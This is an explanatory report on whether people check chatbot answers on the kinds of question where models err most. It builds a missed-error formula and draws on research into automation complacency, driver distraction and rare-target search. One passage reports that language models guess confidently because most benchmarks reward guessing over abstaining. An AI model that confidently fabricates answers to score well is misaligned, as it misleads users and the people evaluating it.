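# Whether people check AI answers where the errors are

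## What it means to check an AI answer, and the claim at issue

A person who asks an AI chatbot a question can accept the answer or check it first. Checking takes time, and people often use chatbots to save time, so many users check only some answers. How much harm this does depends on which answers they leave unchecked, because chatbots are much more accurate on some subjects than on others. Someone who checks answers on subjects where the chatbot is usually right, but not on those where it is often wrong, can check many answers and still catch few errors.

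Suppose a US freelance illustrator starts using a chatbot in the spring of 2025. She asks about things she half knows already, such as when her tax return is due and how to word a reminder to a client who hasn't paid. She checks the tax answers on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website, and they are correct. By the following spring she has stopped checking. That year she took in about $2,000 in cryptocurrency, which she has never dealt with before, and she asks whether she must report it. The chatbot's answer is that crypto income under $3,000 doesn't have to be reported. It reads like the earlier answers, and she leaves the income off her return.

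The illustrator is fictional, but Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* describes a real taxpayer who got the same assurance from a chatbot and is now in trouble with the IRS. Over the year, the illustrator moved to a question the chatbot got wrong and stopped doing the one thing that would have revealed the error.

A chatbot can state a false rule in the same even tone as a true one because it runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict the next word. Often the preceding words are enough to determine what comes next. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops before the year, which a model can complete with "1776". When the training text doesn't determine the answer, the model can still produce a fluent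 continuation, which may be false. Researchers call this a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank. Most of the tests developers use to judge models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. Their analysis also covers models that look things up.

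### Checking, trust and reliance

Checking, or verification, is any act that could reveal that an answer is wrong, such as opening a source, running code or redoing a calculation. Reading the answer over counts only if the reader knows enough to spot a mistake. The Finance Buff, a personal-finance blog, asked several chatbots a tax question about a filer with Social Security income. The right answer was about $1,640, and ChatGPT returned $325. That figure doesn't look odd, and it takes a tax calculator to show that it is about a fifth of the right amount.

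A check can also fail to reveal an error. A careful user might take a chatbot's tax answer to an IRS office, but Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers* that staff at those offices gave incorrect tax-law advice in nearly half of the visits inspectors made. How often people check is therefore a separate question from how often checking a wrong answer reveals the error.

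Trust is a person's belief that the system will perform well. Reliance is acting on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people exercise case by case. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, as does Microsoft's guidance to its customers, reproduced in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include handing a system a task that one should have kept. The narrower sense is the relevant one for counting the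 errors people accept.

It is tempting to treat all of these as one dial, so that more trust means more reliance and less checking. Often they come apart:

- Trust can run ahead of reliance. In a 2026 survey that Quartz reported, 46% of Americans said they trusted AI for tax advice, but only 21% said they would use it to help do their taxes that year.
- People can rely on a system they do not much trust. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI, yet 66% of employees said they relied on its output without evaluating accuracy. (These are different groups, so one should not subtract one figure from the other.) Trust had also fallen since an earlier survey of 17 countries, while adoption had grown.
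- Reliance can shift with the task while trust stays put. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)*, a study of health information, cites experiments in which the complexity of the task changed how far people relied on an AI system but not how far they trusted it.
- Checking can happen and change nothing. Liu and colleagues had 77 people work through three tasks with a chatbot into whose answers they had planted plausible errors. Some of the participants who relied on it most heavily did hesitate and ask follow-up questions, and then adopted the false information anyway.

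Overreliance can grow even when the user's habits stay the same, because whether an act counts as overreliance depends partly on the answer, and therefore on the question. The illustrator relies on the chatbot without harm when she accepts a correct filing date unchecked, but she overrelies when she accepts the incorrect crypto rule in the same way.

### The argument

Journalists have already picked up a version of the worry. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that people may give up fact-checking once AI is right often enough. That covers only the amount of checking, and leaves out where the errors are. The fuller claim has four premises:

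1. As people come to trust a language model, they check a smaller share of its answers.
2. Over the same period their questions move toward harder ground, or toward niche questions: questions about something that people rarely write about, such as a minor person, a local rule or a specialised technique.
3. Language models err more on such questions.
4. People do not redirect their checks to match.

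The conclusion is that the missed-error rate rises. This rate is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the user accepts as right. The model still looks reliable to the user, who never learns of the errors. The underlying condition is called the mismatch, which means that users don't concentrate their checking on the kinds of answer most likely to be wrong.

One of the four premises, that models err more on hard and niche topics, is about models. Researchers can test it without any users by asking a model different kinds of questions and scoring the answers. The other three premises are about how much people check, what they ask and which answers they choose to check. Two of those describe change over time, so testing them requires observing the same people over months rather than surveying them once.

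None of the four is obviously true. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System (2026)* gives a small example of checking that declined. People working with a language-model planning system rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and their trust in this system at 5.5 during the task. They often checked intermediate results early in the session and did so less in the second half. But they were also tired and hurrying to finish, so growing trust may have had little to do with the decline, and a single session is weak evidence of what happens over a year.

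There is some reason to doubt that people are moving toward harder questions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people. Developers who used AI used it mainly to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A single survey cannot show how use is changing, and work on live systems is risky but not necessarily niche.

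The premise about models has better support in theory. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from that training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Niche facts tend to appear once or not at all. Practical tests give more mixed support. In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock described how three NerdWallet staff members each put seven questions to the default versions of three chatbots. The chatbots answered three questions adapted from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals almost perfectly. They did worse on open-ended questions with personal details, and several answers named the wrong state in which to file, which fits the premise. But some answers also got the standard deduction wrong by nearly $3,000, and that is one of the most ordinary facts in the tax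 code, so errors evidently aren't confined to niche facts.

People differ in whether they redirect their checks. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries. Of those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, so errors in answers that seemed right and clear would go unchecked. Another checked more when a mistake would matter more and when the question went beyond what they knew, which is close to what the premise says people fail to do. These are self-reports, and some participants who said they always checked also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically.

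Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* gives a reason to expect the worse policy to prevail. It argues that people who lack expertise in a subject fall back on surface signals, so a summary feels reliable because it reads well. If so, people's judgement is weakest on the questions where checking matters most. Telling them to be careful may not be enough to change this. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, a warning had no significant effect on how often people verified AI answers to maths problems. Some participants already trusted AI at maths, and some blamed the time limit.

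### If only some of the premises hold

If people check less and nothing else changes, they miss more errors. But a user cannot miss more errors than the model makes, so someone who asks only questions that the model nearly always gets right will still miss few. Skipping checks on such questions may even be sensible.

Missed errors would also rise if people kept checking as much as they ever did, in the same proportions, but asked more of the questions that models tend to get wrong. So the conclusion does not strictly depend on the premise that trust erodes checking, although that premise gets the most attention. The shift toward niche questions, however, matters only if models do worse on them, and that weakness does damage only if people ask such questions.

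The premise about redirecting matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. If the illustrator had stopped checking filing dates and started checking crypto rules, her overall rate of checking might have dropped sharply while she missed fewer errors than before. To show a problem, a study therefore has to establish what experienced users stopped checking, not only that they check less.

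The argument also depends on two conditions that are missing from the four premises. The first is that when people check, they find the errors. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that as models improve, the errors that survive checking are the ones students cannot catch, so even diligent checking teaches them that the tool is reliable. The second is that the model's accuracy stays about the same. Saying that models err more on niche questions only compares two kinds of question at one time. If new models improve on niche questions faster than users shift toward asking them, the missed-error rate can fall even if all four premises are true. This is a serious possibility, given how quickly models have improved.

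### Neighbouring problems

Losing the skill to check is a different problem from checking in the wrong place. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, by Conner-Simons, describes a study at the MIT Media Lab in which people who relied on AI for a month to verify facts got worse at detecting misinformation on their own. The illustrator could still read the IRS page on cryptocurrency as well as ever, but she did not open it. The two problems can make each other worse, since a less skilled checker finds fewer errors, but practice, which would help with lost skill, would do little for someone who looks in the wrong place.

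The mismatch also differs from overreliance in general and from automation complacency, the older term for monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Those terms describe how much people accept or how little they monitor. If two users each check 20 of 100 answers, but one checks familiar topics and the other checks niche ones, only the first has the mismatch. Asking both to check more would not address that difference.

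Finally, a user who runs into more errors than before may conclude that the model has got worse, when it has improved and the questions have changed. Repeating the same questions is a way to tell the difference. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes how Mesut Cicek and his colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research had upheld each of more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers, ten times each, in 2024 and again in 2025. The share of correct answers rose from 76.5% to 80%. Because the hypotheses were the same both times, a change in the questions cannot explain the gain. The illustrator can't make this comparison from her own experience, because she asked different questions in her second year than in her first.

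## A way to measure the mismatch between checking and errors

A measure of the mismatch has to record which answers people check as well as how many. The formula below, which is this report's own accounting model, records both. The numbers in the worked example are invented, so they illustrate how the formula works but not how large the problem is.

### The formula

Sort a person's questions into kinds, such as routine, specialised and niche. Each kind has four quantities:

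- q, the share of the person's questions that are of this kind (together, the values of q make up the query mix)
- e, the error rate, or the share of the model's answers to such questions that are wrong
- v, the checking rate, or the share of those answers that the person checks
- d, the detection rate, or the probability that a check of a wrong answer reveals the error

The person catches a wrong answer only by checking it and finding the error, which happens with probability v × d. Adding up the errors that get past gives the missed-error rate, U:

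U = sum over kinds of q × e × (1 − v × d)

Financial auditors reason this way about e and d. Under PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), the US standard on audit risk, the chance of approving materially wrong accounts depends on how likely the accounts are to be wrong and how likely the auditor's procedures are to miss the error. When accounts are more likely to be wrong, the auditor has to reduce the chance of missing an error.

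The formula needs q because chatbot users choose their own questions, whereas auditors don't choose their clients' transactions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how much this can matter with two imaginary models. Both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited will ask it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who decides that the second is good at maths in general will also ask it single-variable calculus and get wrong answers. The second model therefore makes more errors in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

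### The covariance term

If d is the same for every kind of question, the formula splits into an amount of checking and a direction of checking. Write mean(e) for the average error rate over all of a person's questions and mean(v) for the share of all answers that the person checks. Then:

U = mean(e) − d × [mean(e) × mean(v) + Cov(e, v)]

The last term is the covariance of errors and checking. It is positive when people check error-prone kinds more than safe ones, zero when they check every kind at the same rate, and negative when they mostly check the safe kinds. Multiplied by d, it gives how many more errors people catch, as a share of all answers, than they would if they spread the same number of checks evenly.

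A covariance of zero between checking and errors is a mismatch, because the checks aren't concentrated where the errors are. The mismatch is worse the higher the covariance could have been with the same number of checks.

The formula assumes that, within a kind, people are no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. If they can sense which answers are wrong, v has to be their checking rate on the wrong answers alone. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives some idea of how well people can sense this. In the study, 192 people got eight hard medical questions with prepared chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and could open links or search the web. People who saw plain answers reported using web search on 57% of the wrong ones and 48% of the right ones, a gap that could be chance. Another group, which saw each answer broken into reasoning steps with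 an uncertainty score for each, ran searches on about 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones.

So the second group aimed its checks better. But it also searched less overall than the first group, and its final answers were no more accurate. In the terms of the formula, the covariance was positive but mean(v) was lower. (All the questions were hard, so the experiment can't show whether people shift their checks between easy and hard kinds.)

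### A worked example

Suppose the model gets 2% of routine questions wrong, 10% of specialised ones and 30% of niche ones, and that checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time.

Early on, 80% of a user's questions are routine, 15% specialised and 5% niche. Out of 1,000 answers, 46 are wrong (16 routine, 15 specialised and 15 niche). The user checks half the answers of each type, catching about 18 errors and missing about 28. U is 2.76%.

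A year later the mix is 50% routine, 30% specialised and 20% niche, and the user checks only a fifth of answers. Now 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong. The user catches 16 and misses 84, so U is 8.4%. Missed errors have tripled, while the number of errors the user knows about has fallen slightly.

| Situation | Answers wrong | Answers checked | Missed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early mix, early checking | 4.6% | 50%, evenly | 2.76% |
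| Later mix, early checking | 10% | 50%, evenly | 6.0% |
| Early mix, later checking | 4.6% | 20%, evenly | 3.9% |
| Later mix, later checking | 10% | 20%, evenly | 8.4% |
| Later mix, checks on niche questions only | 10% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Later mix, checks on routine questions only | 10% | 20% | 9.7% |
| Later mix, later checking, error rates halved | 5% | 20%, evenly | 4.2% |

In this example, the changed query mix alone adds 3.2 percentage points, and the drop in checking alone adds 1.1. Together they add 5.6 points, more than the sum of the two, because skipped checks let more errors through when more of the answers are wrong. A smaller shift in the mix or a steeper fall in checking could reverse which effect is larger, so the example isn't evidence that the query mix matters more in real life.

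The number of missed errors depends heavily on which answers the user checks. The same 200 checks leave 52 missed errors per 1,000 answers if they all go to niche questions, and 97 if they all go to routine ones. But even the best use of 200 checks doesn't bring the missed-error rate back to its starting level. To do that, the user would have to go back to checking half of all answers and use those checks on the specialised and niche ones, which gives a rate of 2.8%.

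A better model also lowers U. If every error rate halves and the user keeps checking a fifth of answers, spread evenly, U is 4.2%, still well above the starting point. Error rates would have to fall by about two-thirds to offset the change in the user's habits.

### When a check is worth making

Nobody should check everything. A check costs some amount c, mostly in time, and it avoids a loss L if the answer is wrong and the check reveals it. So it is worth making when

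e × d × L > c

If a wrong tax answer costs the illustrator $200 on average and her checks work 80% of the time, a check is worth $3.20 on a routine answer, $16 on a specialised one and $48 on a niche one. If she values the ten minutes a check takes on the IRS website at $5, she should skip the routine answers and check the rest. By this reckoning, she was right to stop looking up filing dates but should have checked the crypto rule.

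Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller version of the rule into a model of a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system. Here, L is the value of a correct result minus the cost of redoing the work, adjusted for the chance that the redone work is also wrong. They prove that a worker who is poor at finding errors can rationally hand over the task and check little, even without bias or misplaced trust. The employer may still lose, because an error can harm the worker much less than it harms the employer.

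People can also choose how hard to check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a theoretical paper on chains of AI agents, gives a rule that also applies to people. Under this rule, a stronger check is worth using when its extra cost is less than the loss from a missed error, multiplied by the probability of an error and by the increase in the share of errors caught. If the illustrator could replace a check that catches half of errors with one that catches 90%, the upgrade would be worth $24 on a niche answer and $1.60 on a routine one.

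*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to sort out if it is missed. Checking is then worth the time whenever the error rate is above about 0.85%. With the invented error rates from the table, Lijo's formula gives a checking time of about 4 minutes for a routine answer, 12 for a specialised one and 18 for a niche one. After that much checking, the chance of a missed error is 0.85% for all three. In this model, a more accurate AI system saves a well-informed user time without reducing missed errors, until it is accurate enough to leave unchecked.

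A user who thinks the error rate is a tenth of the true rate will miss up to ten times as many errors. Lijo tested the direction of this effect on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer's estimate of the share of drafts containing an error was 3% and the true share was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. It let none through when its estimate was correct.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way. In the five studies of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people accepted fewer of an AI system's wrong answers when being right earned them a larger bonus, and when the explanation made the system's mistakes easier to see.

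Checking less is therefore sometimes the right response to experience, because the model may have improved or the stakes may be lower. But the same rule can also justify the mismatch. Suppose that checking a niche answer takes the illustrator an hour, which she values at $30, and catches only 40% of errors. The check is then worth $24, so she is right to skip it, even though the model gets 30% of such questions wrong. Telling her to be more careful would be bad advice, because what she needs is a quicker check or one that catches more errors.

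This is why a low checking rate can't by itself show that someone is complacent. The same problem arises in research on automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* defines the best way for people in a flight simulation to divide their attention and compares participants' behavior with it. Participants whose automation had consistently high reliability used a worse monitoring strategy than the others.

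The rule also reveals a weakness in U: it counts a wrong crypto rule and a misspelt client name as one error each. Someone who checks the answers that matter most may have a mediocre missed-error rate and still avoid most of the harm. Multiplying each term in the formula by the average loss for that kind of question fixes this, provided the losses can be estimated.

### Hard cases

Almost nobody checks a calculator, but a working calculator is almost never wrong, so U stays near zero and the mismatch is negligible. People can still get wrong answers by mistyping or choosing the wrong operation, and they may not notice. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. For 1994 minus 1942, it displayed 60 instead of 52. Only 21% of those who used the calculator on that problem overrode the answer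 or entered the sum again, and only 7% did on a harder division problem. In a later experiment, an incentive for good performance raised overall accuracy but didn't make students more suspicious, which suggests that higher stakes do little to make people check when nothing prompts them to.

The relevant error rate is therefore that of the person and the tool together, and this is also true for chatbots. If the illustrator forgets to mention that she moved to another state in June, the chatbot may correctly answer the question she asked but still give her the wrong rule for her case.

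In the table, the expert who checks only niche answers checks a fifth of the total and misses errors in 5.2% of all answers. Someone who spread checks evenly would have to check 60% of answers to do as well. A survey of how often each person checks would therefore make the expert look careless. But the expert has to know which questions are safe, and chatbots have made mistakes on topics as ordinary as the standard deduction. If the error rate on routine questions were 10% instead of 2%, the expert would miss errors in 9.2% of all answers.

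**A user who checks more but detects less.** Suppose the later user goes from checking a fifth of answers to checking half, but checks by asking the chatbot whether it is sure, which reveals only 30% of the errors in those answers. U goes from 8.4% to 8.5%, so the extra checking does not reduce it. One participant in the medical experiment reported verifying carefully through web search and being very confident, but got half of the yes-or-no questions right, the score expected from guessing.

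*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simulated example with an even worse result. AI agents vote on each case, and a separate AI verifier can overrule them. When the verifier always failed on the same cases that tripped up the agents, checking every case left 11.8% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than the 11.6% with no checking. Checking only the 8% of cases where the vote was closest left 10.4% wrong.

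Cov(e, v) can't detect this problem because it relies on the assumption that checks work equally well on every kind of question. If they don't, the relevant covariance is between e and v × d. The simulation also violates the assumption that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

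### The data a real test needs

To test the argument, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and record what kinds of questions they ask, which answers they check, and how often the model gets each kind of question wrong.

The query mix is the easiest to measure. Researchers can take it from chat logs, provided they define the categories of question in advance and the people sorting the questions don't know which were asked early and which late. Checks are harder to measure because software can log when a user opens a link or runs a search, but not when she phones an accountant or works out a figure on paper. Researchers would also need to pick answers at random and ask users whether they checked them.

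Experts have to measure error rates by scoring a random sample of each kind of answer, because overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy on one kind is low. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), one model scored 93% across a set of business tasks but 32% on reconciliation (finding discrepancies between financial records).

Researchers also can't rely on the answers that users happened to check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the problem with an imaginary cancer screening programme. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. The scan seems to catch 91% of cancers if only the patients with biopsies are counted, but about 57% after correcting for those without. The corrected figure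 depends heavily on a few cases. It would be 87% if one of the 40 patients had cancer instead of five. In a chatbot study, the experts therefore have to score many answers that users accepted without checking. If 2% of routine answers were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain only about four errors.

To find the detection rate, researchers could have experts audit the user's finished work without knowing how it was produced, as Lijo recommends for any study of AI assistance. They could also plant errors and count how many people find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used planted errors to test an AI system that checks scientific papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, from 54% of faulty cross-references to 67% of mathematical mistakes. Because detection varies by type of error, a single value of d may be too crude. Planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones.

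The study would need users who started at different times, because otherwise a new model release could look like an effect of experience. Asking the model the same questions every month would show how much it had changed. Researchers could then combine the early query mix with the later checking rates, and the later mix with the early rates, to find out how much each contributed to any rise in missed errors.

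## What decision aids and search engines showed about checking

Error rates are among the hardest things to measure in a study of chatbot users, but researchers can set them in a laboratory. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studying automation gave people machines that failed at a known rate and counted how many of the failures people noticed. This older work mostly concerns the premise that people check less as they come to trust a system.

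### Monitoring in a flight simulator

In the classic experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those themselves. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

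After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

Steady performance may have dulled people's monitoring as much as good performance did, since the constant-reliability group included some people whose routine was unreliable from start to finish. The effect also appeared only when people had other work to do at the same time. Most chatbot users do have other work, since they often open the chatbot to save time.

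*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and reported that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also examined automation bias, the tendency to let a decision aid's advice replace one's own judgement, which leads people to overlook problems the aid doesn't flag and to follow wrong advice. The review found that this bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems largely to where people direct their attention, which would explain why telling people to be careful does so little to help.

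### Drivers over four weeks

A two-hour simulation can't show what happens as a person gets used to a tool in daily life. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to showing this by lending people cars with Pilot Assist, a Volvo system that controls speed and following distance and keeps the car in its lane. The driver still has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation.

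*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covered ten drivers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. Analysts watched video of the drivers on highways and similar roads and recorded how much of the time they were eating, grooming, using a phone or doing something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

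| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 and 1.0 | 5.7% and 18.8% | 12.1% and 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 and 0.6 | 7.4% and 24.7% | 12.8% and 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 and 7.9 | 31.8% and 33.7% | 15.2% and 18.7% |

Groups A and B fit the premise well. At first they were less distracted with the system on than when driving manually, as one might expect of people trying something new. By the second fortnight they were more distracted with it on. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and hardly changed.

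These percentages come from very little driving. Group B's later figure is based on 0.6 hours with the system on, which included about nine minutes of distraction. The rise in group A's overall distraction could be chance. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that once the first ten drivers had got used to Pilot Assist, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as in manual driving. But even in the last two weeks, group A had both hands off for only 6.2% of the time with the system on, and group B almost never did.

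Volvo also updated the software between groups. Group C's training stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits, and group C drove far more than the others. Any of these differences could explain why its drivers were inattentive from the beginning. Or they may have become complacent within days, too quickly to show up in a comparison of two-week periods.

The study lasted just four weeks and measured attention to the road, which is only roughly comparable to checking an answer. Still, it followed the same people in ordinary life, and attention declined with use in two of the three groups.

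Requiring people to show that they are paying attention may not help much. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which many Tesla drivers soon learned the timing of the car's attention reminders. A driver can nudge the wheel every few seconds without watching the road any more closely.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, raised an objection that applies to most of this research. A person is complacent only if they monitor less than they should, and missing failures doesn't prove that. Suppose a pilot's other tasks make it best to look at a gauge once every 30 seconds, and each failure shows for ten seconds. A pilot who does exactly that will still miss two failures in three. To establish complacency, researchers have to work out how often the person should look and then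 record how often they do. The same reasoning underlies the rule for when a check is worth making.

The 1993 experiment doesn't meet this standard, because it counted detected failures and had no optimum to compare them with. A partial defence is that both sets of participants had the same tasks, so a heavy workload alone can't explain why one set caught more failures. But if the routine fails more often in some ten-minute blocks than in others, it may be sensible to look more often during those blocks.

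*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measures participants against a calculated optimum. Those with constant, highly reliable automation did worse by that measure, as expected if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain their poor performance.

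The optimum is debatable. In this model, the best way to divide attention doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is, so someone who looked at a more reliable system less often would be careless. Under the checking rule, the same person might be reasonable, because a lower error rate justifies fewer checks.

The Volvo study also didn't calculate how often a driver should look at the road. It compared partly automated driving with manual driving, when people were also distracted for roughly 10% to 19% of the time. The drivers arguably watched the road too little, since the owner's manual makes them responsible for speed, distance and steering throughout, and federal investigators have found that inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes of partly automated cars. These are good reasons to worry about drivers who eat lunch with the system on, but they don't measure the gap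 between how much attention the drivers paid and how much they should have paid.

There is fairly good evidence that people monitor a steady system less, but weaker evidence that they monitor it too little. This is because none of these studies shows people starting at a calculated optimum level of monitoring and then dropping below it.

### Missing what is rare

People can also look straight at an error and miss it, and they do so more often when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with a task somewhat like airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

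Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the leading explanation. Searchers decide how much evidence to require before calling something a target and how long to keep looking before giving up. When targets are rare, they demand more evidence and may give up sooner. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from everything else) stays about the same, while their criterion (how ready they are to say "target") shifts toward "no".

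Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed the simpler explanation that people who press "no target" hundreds of times in a row may get into a rhythm, see the target a moment too late and have no way to take the answer back. They had 20 people search for tools among other objects and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the displays held one and 31% when 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance.

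On this account, the effect should affect radiologists very little. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas participants in the experiment spent less than three seconds on each display. An earlier study of image readers had also found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, later tested this in a clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found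 seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The two readings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. It might also have made them readier to call a case suspicious, since a false alarm had no consequences. They did raise slightly more false alarms in the laboratory (27% of healthy cases against 20%), though the difference could be due to chance. A perfect version of the experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

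Airport screeners show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags. Banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. That is part of the reason for planting test errors to keep reviewers alert.

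For chatbot answers, the low-prevalence effect means that a person's detection rate can fall as the model improves. Suppose a user checks 1,000 answers and a better model cuts the number of wrong ones from 100 to 10. If the detection rate stayed at 88%, the user would go from missing 12 errors to missing about one. If it fell to 70%, as it did for the radiologists, the user would miss three. The effect reduces the benefit of the better model, but the user still misses far fewer errors than before.

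Errors that are rare overall could do more harm when they are common on one kind of question. A user who mostly asks routine questions learns that errors hardly ever turn up, and may then demand too much evidence before doubting an answer about cryptocurrency. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, offers a hint of this in data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff attributes this to people adjusting to how often each item appears and giving low priority to the ones they almost never see. The rarest items may also have been less familiar to the players. Users could similarly overlook an error they meet twice a year,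 even if the model makes it on every third question of that kind.

Whether the effect carries over may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments, including one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying abnormal blood cells. In these experiments, rare targets made people more reluctant to say "target" only if they learned after each decision whether it had been right. People seem to learn from a long run of confirmed "no" answers that targets are rare. But feedback can't be essential, because Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without it when people couldn't correct themselves.

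Chatbot users get feedback mainly on the answers they check. Each time the illustrator looked up a filing date and found the chatbot had it right, she had more reason to expect the next answer to be right. She usually didn't find out whether the answers she left unchecked were right. So her evidence about the chatbot came from the questions on which it was most accurate.

### Trust in search results

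In the automation studies, researchers mostly chose the task. People who use a search engine choose their own questions, which makes them more like chatbot users.

*In Google We Trust* (Pan and colleagues, 2007) tracked students' eyes as they searched Google. Some students saw the results in their normal order. For others, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole first page. Students relied partly on the ranking to judge the results, strongly favouring links near the top even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant than ones further down.

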